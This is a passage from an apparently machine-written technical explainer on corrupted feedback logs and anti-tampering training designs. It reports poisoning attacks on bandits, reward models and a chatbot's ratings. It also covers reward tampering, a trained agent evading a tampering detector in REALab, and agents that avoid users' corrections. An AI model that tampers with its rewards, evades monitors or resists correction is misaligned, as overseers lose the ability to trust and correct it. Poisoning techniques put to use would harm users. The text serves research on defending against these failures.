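Bottou and colleagues recommend stating the isolation assumption openly and checking it constantly. Revenue alone is a poor check, because a company can increase it for a while at the expense of users and advertisers. They also suggest measuring how relevant human judges find the ads and estimating the benefit to advertisers. On the news site, a regular survey asking readers whether they were glad they had clicked could serve the same purpose.

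Another approach is to choose a reward that reflects the likely reaction. When tuning Bing's auctions, Bottou and colleagues maximised advertiser value instead of revenue. They treated it as a rough stand-in for future revenue, since satisfied advertisers are likely to keep bidding.

Engineers can also model a longer stretch of the linked graph. Bottou and colleagues consider this relatively easy for all the pages a user sees in a thirty-minute session, but practically impossible for several weeks. For slower reactions, they borrow a method from physics. They assume the company changes a setting slowly enough for everybody to adjust, and estimate how a very small change would affect the system once the reactions have settled.

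They work this out for advertisers. Let $Y_a$ be the expected number of clicks that advertiser $a$ receives, $Z_a$ the expected cost, $b_a$ the bid and $V_a$ the value of a click to that advertiser. A rational advertiser chooses the bid that maximises $V_aY_a-Z_a$. At the best bid, a slightly higher one would add as much cost as value, so

$$V_a=\frac{\partial Z_a/\partial b_a}{\partial Y_a/\partial b_a}.$$

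If raising a bid by one cent would bring ten more clicks and cost five dollars more, a click must be worth about 50 cents to the advertiser. Bing can't randomise bids to measure these effects, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they made. But it ranks ads by bid times predicted click probability, so it can randomise the prediction instead, with the same effect on which ads appear.

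Knowing the values, the engineers can calculate how strongly each advertiser's bid would respond to a small change in a setting $\theta$. Write $db_a/d\theta$ for that response. For a quantity $Y$, such as revenue, the total effect per unit of change in the setting is then

$$\frac{dY}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\theta}+\sum_a \frac{db_a}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial b_a}.$$

The first term is the effect under the isolation assumption, with everyone's bids unchanged. The sum adds the effect of advertisers' reactions. For example, a change might raise revenue by 2% at existing bids but only by 0.5% after advertisers lower their bids.

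The method applies only to small changes and assumes that advertisers know how their bids affect their results. Ads that rarely appear provide too little data, and for advertisers who bid extremely high, the method gives only a minimum value per click. It also leaves out advertisers who might start bidding after the change. Bottou and colleagues say the same approach could cover users if experiments showed how people respond to better or worse ads, but they had not done this.

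Even a perfect version would not protect users if the reward were wrong. On the news site described earlier, a quarter of habituated readers lose the habit each round, and the sensational item gets 10% of visits. Giving that item one more percentage point of visits would lower the click rate by about 0.002 points if readers' tastes stayed as they are, but would raise it by about 0.006 points once readers had adjusted. An engineer who ignored this change in tastes would keep the plain item, while one who accounted for it correctly and still maximised clicks would start habituating readers on purpose.

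## How can people outside the system corrupt the log?

Outsiders can corrupt a log by sending false clicks or ratings, altering stored records, or changing the model that scores those records. The learner then works as designed, but on false data. A false click carries no information about what any reader wants, unlike a click from a habituated reader, who does want to read the item.

### Who gains from false feedback

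Advertisers have a motive to corrupt the log. Bottou and colleagues point out that an advertiser could push an irrelevant ad up Bing's results page by temporarily raising its bid. The deceptive ads mentioned earlier also profit advertisers at users' expense, though their clicks come from real people. Both tricks reflect a conflict of interest, since users' continued satisfaction matters more to the search engine than to the advertisers. Search engines have therefore added measures of relevance and user satisfaction to the score that ranks the ads.

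Click fraud adds clicks to the log that don't reflect any interest in the ad. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) lists it alongside fake ratings in recommenders and malicious users who poison a learner's feedback. Not everyone who corrupts feedback wants money. In 2016, for example, Twitter users led the chatbot Tay into making racist and misogynistic remarks.

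### Why weighting magnifies a false click

Suppose the news site has a log of 10,000 visits. The old policy showed a familiar article on half of them, and 10% of those readers clicked. It showed a rare article on 100 visits, or 1%, and five of those readers clicked. For a policy that always shows the rare article, each of those 100 records has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, so the IPS estimate is 5 × 100/10,000 = 0.05, which is correct.

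Now someone changes ten of the rare article's non-clicks into clicks. Its estimate rises to 15 × 100/10,000 = 0.15, overtaking the familiar article's 0.10, although only 0.1% of the log is false. Ten false clicks on the familiar article would have added 10 × 2/10,000 = 0.002 to its estimate.

One false reward of 1 on an action with propensity 0.01 counts as much as 100 false rewards in a log the new policy collected itself. Self-normalising doesn't help, because all the rare article's records have the same weight and 15% of them now show a click. Clipping the weights at 10 lowers the corrupted estimate to 0.015, but it would also lower the uncorrupted one to 0.005.

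An outsider who can only visit the site must do more to get the same effect. A bot needs about 1,000 visits to see the rare article ten times. If it clicks on the article every time, and on nothing else, the estimate becomes 15 × 100/11,000, or about 0.14. We would expect the same estimate if one visitor in eleven always clicked on the article, so the bot has no more influence than its share of the traffic. People can get the full magnification if they can choose which records are false, for example by editing the log or by knowing when the site will show the rare article. A fraud filter that looks only for unusual numbers of clicks could still miss the bot, because the bot clicks only ten times.

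### Rewards, propensities and reward models

The most direct way for outsiders to corrupt the log is to alter its rewards. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) showed that slight changes to logged rewards could make a learner choose an attacker's preferred action in a context the attacker selected.

Wrong propensities also distort the estimate, because they change the weights. Companies that never stored propensities must estimate them from the logged contexts and actions, so an attacker can distort them indirectly by changing the log. Lobo, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024), using simulated medical and control tasks in which each action affects what happens next. Their attacker makes small changes to the recorded contexts, such as a patient's measurements, to get a bad policy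 approved or a good one rejected. The attacker knows the data, the policy and the evaluation method. They consider this level of knowledge realistic in healthcare, where researchers often publish models so that others can check them.

Altering 3% to 5% of the contexts was enough to produce errors of over 340% in the HIV treatment task and 100% in the Mountain Car task. Random changes had little effect. The table summarises the errors, relative to the original estimate, for four kinds of evaluation method. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

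| Task | Learned value model | Importance weights | Self-normalised weights | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 0.9–1.0% | 9–11% | 0.7% | 3–4% |
| HIV treatment | 343–441% | 1–2% | 0–0.1% | 140–893% |
| Gridworld | 95–98% | 97–98% | 0% | 26–27% |
| Cartpole | 0% | over 4 billion % | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | under 0.1% | 98–100% | 100% | under 0.1% |

In the HIV result, the method with the 343–441% error learned a model of long-term reward from the altered contexts. It doesn't use propensities, so the error has little to do with them. Cartpole shows the danger of weights more clearly. The researchers kept every estimated propensity at 0.01 or above, but the product of many weights can still be enormous. Lobo and colleagues suggest that self-normalisation usually helped because it limits the influence of any one record, though it gave no protection in Mountain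 Car.

A site can close this indirect route by recording each propensity when it makes the choice. Altered contexts then can't change the propensity that the estimate divides by, though they can still change the probability that the new policy gives to a logged action.

The third target is the reward model, which developers sometimes download from a public site to score logged outputs. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who leaves the log unchanged but slightly alters this model's parameters before training, which would be wireheading if the learner did it itself.

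The change an attacker needs to make gets smaller as the number of features grows. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, each about 1 in size. Moving every weight by $1/d$ in the right direction shifts the score by about 1. The overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares, is $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.1 for 100 features and 0.01 for 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an attacker can dictate a learner's entire sequence of choices if there are more features than constraints, where the number of constraints is roughly the number of options times the number of rounds. The change needed for this attack also shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$.

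They tested the attack on a program that used two public reward models to find the best of five image generators. The log held 100 images from each generator for each of 30 prompts. On about 80% of the prompts, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. Random changes to the parameters were ineffective, even when larger. In simulations, the attack also defeated two algorithms designed for corrupted rewards. Those algorithms are designed to handle interference with rewards as they arrive, whereas an altered model can change every score from the start.

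Shuffling part of the log before training made the attack much less successful, because the attacker had tailored the changes to the original order. The main tests covered runs of 100 to 1,000 rounds. The proof requires more features than a log of millions of clicks would have, so the result is most relevant to short evaluations.

### Steering a chatbot with ratings

A chatbot's users can't edit its log or its reward model. They control their prompts and ratings, but the model writes the responses. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) investigated whether users can teach a model something false with prompts and ratings alone. The simulated attacker used prompts that made the model state a false claim some of the time, then upvoted those responses and downvoted the correct ones.

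They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated responses, 10% of them from the attacker. When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it picked the false one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the prompts, compared with 5% before. The rate was 97% for an attacker who could write the training examples directly. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

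The number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this happens because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them. The news site has a similar weakness, because thousands of honest clicks on other articles don't correct the estimate for the rare one.

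The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False facts then appeared only with far more false ratings, and even when these made up half of 10,000 examples, just 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception, since only 200 false ratings led the model to use a way of connecting to websites that skips a security check in 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already does is easier than replacing what it knows. A different training method, DPO, produced smaller effects of about 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. Commercial chatbots may have safeguards that these experiments lacked.

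### Estimators that discount extreme rewards

One defence is to limit how much any record can add to the estimate. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the average of the weighted rewards with

$$\hat V_\lambda(\pi)=\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda w_i r_i}\Big),\qquad \lambda<0 .$$

With $\lambda=-0.1$, a record with no reward adds 1 to the sum, a weighted reward of 10 adds 0.37, and one of 100 adds almost nothing, so increasing it further has almost no effect. On a log with few rewards, a single record can raise the estimate by at most about $10/n$, while IPS has no such limit.

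| Estimator | Familiar article | Rare article, honest log | Rare article, ten false clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −0.1 | 0.091 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The new estimator ranks the familiar article first despite the false clicks. But it would do the same if all 15 clicks were real and the rare article were the better choice. Because it treats real and false clicks alike, it protects against false clicks on rare actions but also misses some rare actions that are good.

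Behnamnia and colleagues measured this bias on clean, heavy-tailed data with a true mean of 1. Their estimator was off by about 0.16 on average, whether it had 10 records or 10,000, while the plain average was off by less than 0.02. But the plain average varied so much between samples that its mean squared error with 10,000 records was 0.84, compared with 0.05 for their estimator. Moving $\lambda$ towards zero as the log grows removes the bias, but also brings the estimator closer to IPS. Their bound on the learned policy's shortfall includes a term for corrupted rewards that remains however long the log is.

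They also trained policies to recognise handwritten characters from a log in which the logging policy was right 79% of the time. With clean records, their method reached 88.6% accuracy, about the same as the best alternative. When they corrupted rewards at random with probability one half, it reached 88.7%, while two of the other methods fell to 83% and 63%. Severe errors in the propensities reduced its accuracy to 82%, still the best result. This is good evidence that the method resists random noise, but weaker evidence that it resists attackers, since Lobo and colleagues found that random changes had little effect while targeted ones caused large errors.

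### Learning when some records are false

Even the best algorithm can't fully repair a corrupted log. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who inspects the log and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its records with arbitrary ones. If there are $d$ combinations of context and action and no decision affects later ones, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than some constant times $d\,\varepsilon$.

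The proof uses the same weakness as the ten false clicks. At least one combination makes up no more than $1/d$ of the log, and an attacker who puts all the false records there can shift its average reward by $d\,\varepsilon$. In the news example, the rare article has 1% of the records and 0.1% of the log is false, so the possible shift is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The engineers see a click rate of 0.15 for the rare article and 0.10 for the familiar one. If no clicks are false, the rare article is better by 0.05. If someone has added false clicks, its real rate may be 0.05, which makes it worse by 0.05. Whichever article the engineers choose, they lose 0.05 in click rate in one of the two cases. A longer log doesn't help if the same share of it is false.

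If every action appears often enough in the log, Zhang and colleagues can get close to this limit with regression methods that resist outliers, without knowing how much of the log is false. When some actions are too rare, they use pessimism, which means subtracting a margin for uncertainty from their estimates. That margin must also allow for false records, so setting it requires an upper bound on the share of the log that is corrupted.

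Suppose the site uses a simplified margin that allows for 0.1% false records. It subtracts 0.1 from the rare article's estimate and 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 from the familiar one's. The scores become 0.05 and 0.098, so the site keeps the familiar article. If the log was in fact clean, this choice loses 0.05 clicks per visit. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method avoids this dilemma on patchy logs. Without information about whether the log is corrupted, any method that becomes nearly optimal on clean logs can lose half of the full reward range on a corrupted one. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Zhang, 2023) later covers more flexible models, but its method still requires the total amount of corruption as an input.

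Learners that can keep experimenting are in a better position because they can try a suspicious action again. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) assumes that the amount of corruption from fake users is limited in total but unknown to the learner in advance, and looks for methods whose losses grow gradually with that amount. The news site could retest the rare article by showing it on 10% of visits in a new trial. Ten false clicks in 10,000 visits would then add only 0.01 to the article's estimate. But if the article really is worse, some readers would get a worse article during the trial.

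### Limits on how far a ranking can move

Search engines can also restrict what the learner does with feedback, whether or not the feedback is true. Many methods for learning rankings from clicks assume a model of user behaviour, such as that people are less likely to look at lower results. Earlier safety guarantees relied on these assumptions, so they fail when clicks are deliberately misleading. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) proposes a method called PRPO that doesn't need these assumptions.

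PRPO starts from an existing ranking that the designers consider safe. Each position has a value, which is highest at the top. Moving a promising document up raises the training score only until its new position is worth a fixed multiple of its old one, and a corresponding limit applies to moving documents down. Suppose false clicks lead the learner to rate a spam page in sixth place as excellent. With a common measure of position value and a multiple of 1.15, moving the page to first place raises the training score no more than moving it to fourth.

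Gupta and colleagues prove that for any loss in ranking quality the designers will tolerate, some setting of the limits keeps the best-scoring ranking from losing more than that. The proof makes no assumption about how users click. The limits also restrict improvements, and if they are strict enough to rule out any loss, they leave the ranking essentially unchanged.

They tested the method on three public search datasets with simulated users who did the opposite of what the click model assumed, and so tended to click on irrelevant documents. With fixed limits, ranking quality never fell by more than about 10% to 20%, depending on the dataset. Another method, whose safety depended on the assumed click model, got much worse as the log grew, because its penalty for leaving the old ranking shrinks with more data.

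On honest clicks, PRPO eventually performed as well as the best existing method, but only when the researchers relaxed the limits as data accumulated. They kept the limits fixed in the tests with hostile users. A site therefore has to choose between keeping the limits fixed for lasting protection and relaxing them to get the full benefit of a long log of honest clicks.

The guarantee is also relative to the starting ranking. If false clicks had already shaped that ranking, PRPO would preserve much of the damage. If a site resets the limits each time it retrains, a persistent attacker could move a page to the top in stages, just as the worthless headlines spread under a cap of 10.

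## Which training designs remove the incentive to tamper?

Several training designs remove the incentive to tamper, under stated assumptions, by rewarding a system only for results that tampering can't improve. None of them corrects a reward that was already wrong, and most need something that a log of clicks lacks, such as ratings of answers that no user received.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

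Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to look for incentives. Like Bottou and colleagues' graph of Bing's ad system, these diagrams have arrows from causes to effects, but they also mark which nodes are the system's decisions and which are the rewards it maximises. However capable the system is, it can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path doesn't prove that there is an incentive, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another.

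On the news site, the choice of article affects the reader's tastes, and those tastes affect next month's clicks. Only a learner that adds up clicks over many months counts those later clicks as rewards.

In Everitt and colleagues' running example, a program pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. A user corrects the function when the program passes by, and two other squares let the program change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. A program that maximises its total reward makes both rewards positive and collects everything. It has an incentive to tamper because its actions can change the reward function, which determines its later rewards.

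A system may also gain by changing the feedback that trains the reward function, or by giving the function false inputs. A self-driving car would give it false inputs if it exploited a GPS bug that made the car appear to have arrived.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Suppose the program scores every imagined future with the reward function it has now, not the one that would be in place by then. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function at that time, a program planning at time $k$ replaces the first of these sums with the second:

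$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Rewriting the function no longer raises the score of a plan. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function.

This design has a side effect that depends on how the program plans. If the program considers that correcting its reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always pursue its current goal, it neither avoids the user nor touches the reward squares, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected it. However, it may undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them. It also doesn't try to protect its reward function from accidents.

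Both versions need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the program's actions, and need its scores to depend only on the state of the world. The version that anticipates corrections also assumes that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the program might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

Chatbot training can already come close to this design. If a company fits a reward model to past ratings and freezes it while training the chatbot, nothing the chatbot writes can change the reward model. But the reward model becomes outdated, and the chatbot can exploit its errors until the company refits it.

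This design helps less with recommenders. A rule that gives one point per click never changes, so freezing it does not stop a long-horizon recommender from habituating its readers. If we treat the readers' tastes as the reward function, the privacy assumption fails, because tastes also affect what people read next and whether they come back.

### Preventing false inputs

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for false inputs. One gives the reward function the full history of what the system did and observed, so that it can withhold reward after tampering. They prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed rule reliably performs the task. However, the function in their proof rewards only that exact rule. Designers would have to know the rule to write the function, in which case they could program the system to follow it.

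The other remedy bases the reward on the system's beliefs about the world. A program that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera still has reason to represent the diamond's real position, because it needs the position to predict what it will see later. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the system's observations sometimes reveal the truth.

A chatbot trained on logs could use the full history. If the log of Williams and colleagues' booking assistant also contained the booking tool's output, a paid rater or an automatic check could compare that output with what the chatbot told the user. The user's rating alone isn't enough, so the company would have to pay for this check. Rewarding beliefs would be harder, because designers would have to interpret the chatbot's internal states.

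### Rewards that the system can't steer

A system that learns its reward from people could ask only those who will give a convenient answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Achieving that goal earns 10 points if it is to become a banker and 1 point if it is to become a doctor.

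If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, because the system's actions change which reward function it should expect to end up with. A child who maximises points asks the mother even if asking her loses a point, since 9 is still more than 1. Under either goal alone, giving up that point only lowers the score.

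A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not change, as it would if the parents always agreed.

A system can still have an incentive to tamper when the learning process isn't riggable, meaning that the system can't change the expected outcome. Suppose a coin decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program can choose beforehand to swap its goal, so that it earns a point when its side loses instead of when it wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win earns the point, so the process isn't riggable. But the program will swap the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

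Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened if nobody had switched the system on. Suppose the goal is written in an envelope. The system can't influence what somebody wrote an hour ago, but if the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write its own. If the goal is instead what the envelope *would have contained* in an hour had nobody switched the system on, the system can still write a message but gains nothing by doing so.

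The test uses a grid where each move loses 0.1 points and the father is closer than the mother. The counterfactual learner's goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother first, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
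| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner avoids asking because, until it asks, it gives the banker's goal a 50% probability. The comparison favours the counterfactual learner, since the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct, but it shows that an ordinary learner may avoid learning something it can already predict.

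Everitt and colleagues describe another uninfluenceable design, in which the system treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. Corrupting the feedback would only make it less informative. The designers must specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because no data on the intended reward exist. If they get this wrong, the system may dismiss genuine corrections. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the system might forcefully interrogate a user, because it benefits from more information.

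**"Counterfactual" has two meanings here.** In counterfactual risk minimisation, it means re-weighting a log to estimate what another policy would have earned. In these designs, it means the reward depends on what would have happened without the system's influence. An importance-weighted estimate can be perfectly accurate even if the system has influenced the reward being estimated.

A recommender trained once on an old log could not have influenced the ratings it learns from. It can influence the ratings in later logs, so retraining on those could reward tampering. To keep learning without this problem, a site could permanently give a random group of readers an older, trusted policy and fit the new recommender's reward model only to their ratings. Those ratings would estimate what all readers would have thought without the new recommender, provided the groups didn't influence each other.

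This would give the site far less data and those readers an older service. Another drawback, Everitt and colleagues point out, is that a counterfactual learner may ignore a correction that people would not have made without its influence, since readers who never used the new recommender can't complain about its faults.

### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a question-answering system, or "oracle", that might manipulate people through its answers, for example with a forecast that makes itself come true. Their *counterfactual oracle* design occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward.

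If $I$ is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and $S(F,o)$ scores the answer $o$ against the outcome $F$, the reward is

$$R=I\cdot S(F,o).$$

With a suitable score, such as the negative squared error, the oracle's best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. The reward can't depend on how readers respond, because it is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two parallel worlds and finds no path to the oracle's reward from the world where people read the answer.

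Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit, but publishing a forecast changed that profit to 70% of the fixed figure plus 60% of the forecast. If a company's fixed profit was 6, publishing a forecast of 6 would raise it to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for published forecasts could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be without a published forecast.

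The design suits only questions whose answers an automatic system can later check. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must try the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People also cannot ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then have an incentive to predict how the second's answer will affect the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which people do read the answers, but the oracle plans with a model in which they don't.

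A recommendation that nobody sees gets no clicks, so a recommender can't use this design to choose articles. It can use a similar one for the predictions behind those choices. For example, an ad company that prints popular ads in larger type could choose the type size at random on 1% of visits and train its popularity predictor only on those visits. It would need 100 times as much traffic to collect the same number of training records.

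### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method under which the system can still tamper but usually gains nothing by it. The system learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences.

1. The system draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
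2. It independently draws a second action from the same policy and asks the supervisor about that one.
3. The supervisor scores the second action. The first action may have corrupted the channel through which the score arrives.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely according to the score. The first action gets no credit.

Suppose a system can either help, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. It currently does each half the time.

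| Training method | Average score for helping | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Score the action carried out | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled, tampering raises every score | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled, tampering raises only its own score | 1 | 5 |

In the second row, half of all scores are 10 points too high, whichever action the system asked about. Both averages rise by 5, so helping still averages one point more.

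The same cancellation occurs in general. Write $k$ for the action that the system asks about, $\delta(k)$ for its true approval and $c$ for the amount added by tampering. A standard *policy gradient* method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the score times $\nabla\log\pi(k)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Because $c$ depends on the action carried out and not on $k$, the average change is

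$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The last factor is zero, since probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\sum_k \pi(k)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(k)}{\pi(k)}=\nabla\sum_k\pi(k)=\nabla 1=0 .$$

On average, then, training proceeds as if nobody had tampered.

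Random exploration in a log also relies on an independent draw, but it breaks the link between an action and its context, such as the link between stone size and the doctors' choice of treatment. Decoupling breaks the link between an action and its own recorded reward, which random exploration leaves intact. Without decoupling, if a chatbot begged for a high rating on a random tenth of visits, IPS would accurately measure how much begging raises ratings, and training would then favour begging.

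The same idea can work on a log if each record contains an independently drawn query, its propensity and its score. The weights average 1, so shifting every score equally adds the same constant to every policy's IPS estimate. On a short log, the designers would still need self-normalisation or a similar correction to avoid propensity overfitting.

**Failures.** The proof requires tampering to affect all scores equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. In the table's last row, tampering raises only the scores for tampering. If the system tampers with probability $p$, the average score for tampering is $10p$, compared with 1 for helping. Training then makes tampering rarer if $p$ starts below 10% and more common if it starts above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could survive if tampering that affects scores unequally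 is rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

Mixing data from different versions of the policy can also restore the incentive to tamper. A version that often tampers also often asks for feedback on tampering, so those queries tend to coincide with inflated scores. Uesato and colleagues showed this in the two-action example with a decoupled form of Q-learning. When they weighted each update by the inverse of the query's probability, the program settled on helping in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the weights and in none without decoupling.

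### Tests in REALab

Simulators normally deliver rewards to an agent through a channel it can't alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a 3D world without such a channel. The world stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that moves the blocks changes the reward it reads.

Uesato and colleagues trained programs there to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback was ever more than 10 points off. The program in the first row had secure rewards but still moved the blocks occasionally.

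| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Approval alone produced most of the improvement. Programs trained on approval maximise only the current score, so they had no incentive to seek out the blocks, but they still moved any they happened to pass. Decoupling reduced tampering further, in one case to the level of the program with secure rewards.

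Penalising detected tampering failed. The detector had caught every case when the researchers tested it on a separate program, but the program trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and evaded detection in 46% of episodes.

These are averages over two training runs, and the approval came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards, not from human supervisors, who would be slower and less reliable. In a second task, where the approver had learned to avoid tampering, programs trained on approval tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, whether or not the approval was decoupled.

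Ordinary clicks and thumbs-up ratings can't provide decoupled approval, because users react to what they received. A chatbot company could instead draw two replies to each prompt, send one to the user and have a rater judge the other. The rater would have to imagine how the conversation would have continued after the unsent reply, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge is harder than judging what happened. If the user did the rating, the effect of a charming reply that made them more generous towards everything would cancel out, but the effect of a reply that persuaded them of a false claim would not, because they would then favour other replies that made the same claim.

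Kumar and colleagues expect most real systems that learn from stored data to alternate between collecting data and learning, so these systems could also have opportunities to tamper.

### Leaving users' tastes out of the objective

A recommender has to influence some things, such as whether readers find what they want, but designers may not want it to gain reward by changing readers' tastes or political views. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call things like tastes and political views *delicate* in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, because it is hard to specify a good reward for them and deliberate influence on them can easily cause harm.

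The method removes the causal paths from the system's action to its reward that run through a delicate part of the world, in this case users' tastes. If $a$ is the system's action, $\bar a$ a default action and $Z_a$ the users' tastes after action $a$, training replaces the reward $R(a,Z_a)$ with $R(a,Z_{\bar a})$. The new reward still counts every other effect of the action.

In the simplest example, a program earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the program could push that person into the river. The new objective scores each plan as if the person had stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the program takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the program takes the short way. It has no incentive to move the person, but its choice of route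 still depends on where the person is.

Designers can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming how tastes normally develop, or by keeping tastes as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues show that several other designs make one of these choices. For instance, current-RF optimisation keeps the reward function as it is now, and decoupled approval uses a second draw from the same policy for its default.

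All three estimates slowed the drift in users' interests in the news recommender simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, with ten types of users and ten types of articles. None noticeably reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. None stopped the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat.

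The design is therefore safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They regard it as hard to prove and point out that several earlier designs implicitly depend on it. The example of the news readers doesn't meet this condition, because exploration alone showed them enough sensational items to habituate them.

A recommender could use this method, but not with logs alone. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions, so the designers need a model of how tastes change. As a crude substitute, the news site could judge each item only by the clicks of new readers, whose tastes it hasn't yet affected. Those readers slightly prefer the plain item, so the site would keep it no matter how many regular readers became habituated. But the site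 would have to discard most of its log and would ignore regular readers whose tastes had changed for good reasons.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Systems that carry out long tasks need some foresight, but training on long-term results also rewards plans that involve tampering. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, supply the foresight through an overseer instead. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the system maximises only

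$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r_{\text{now}}+r_{\text{approval}},$$

where the second term is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Since no later reward counts towards the current action, the system gains nothing by preparing a future exploit. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

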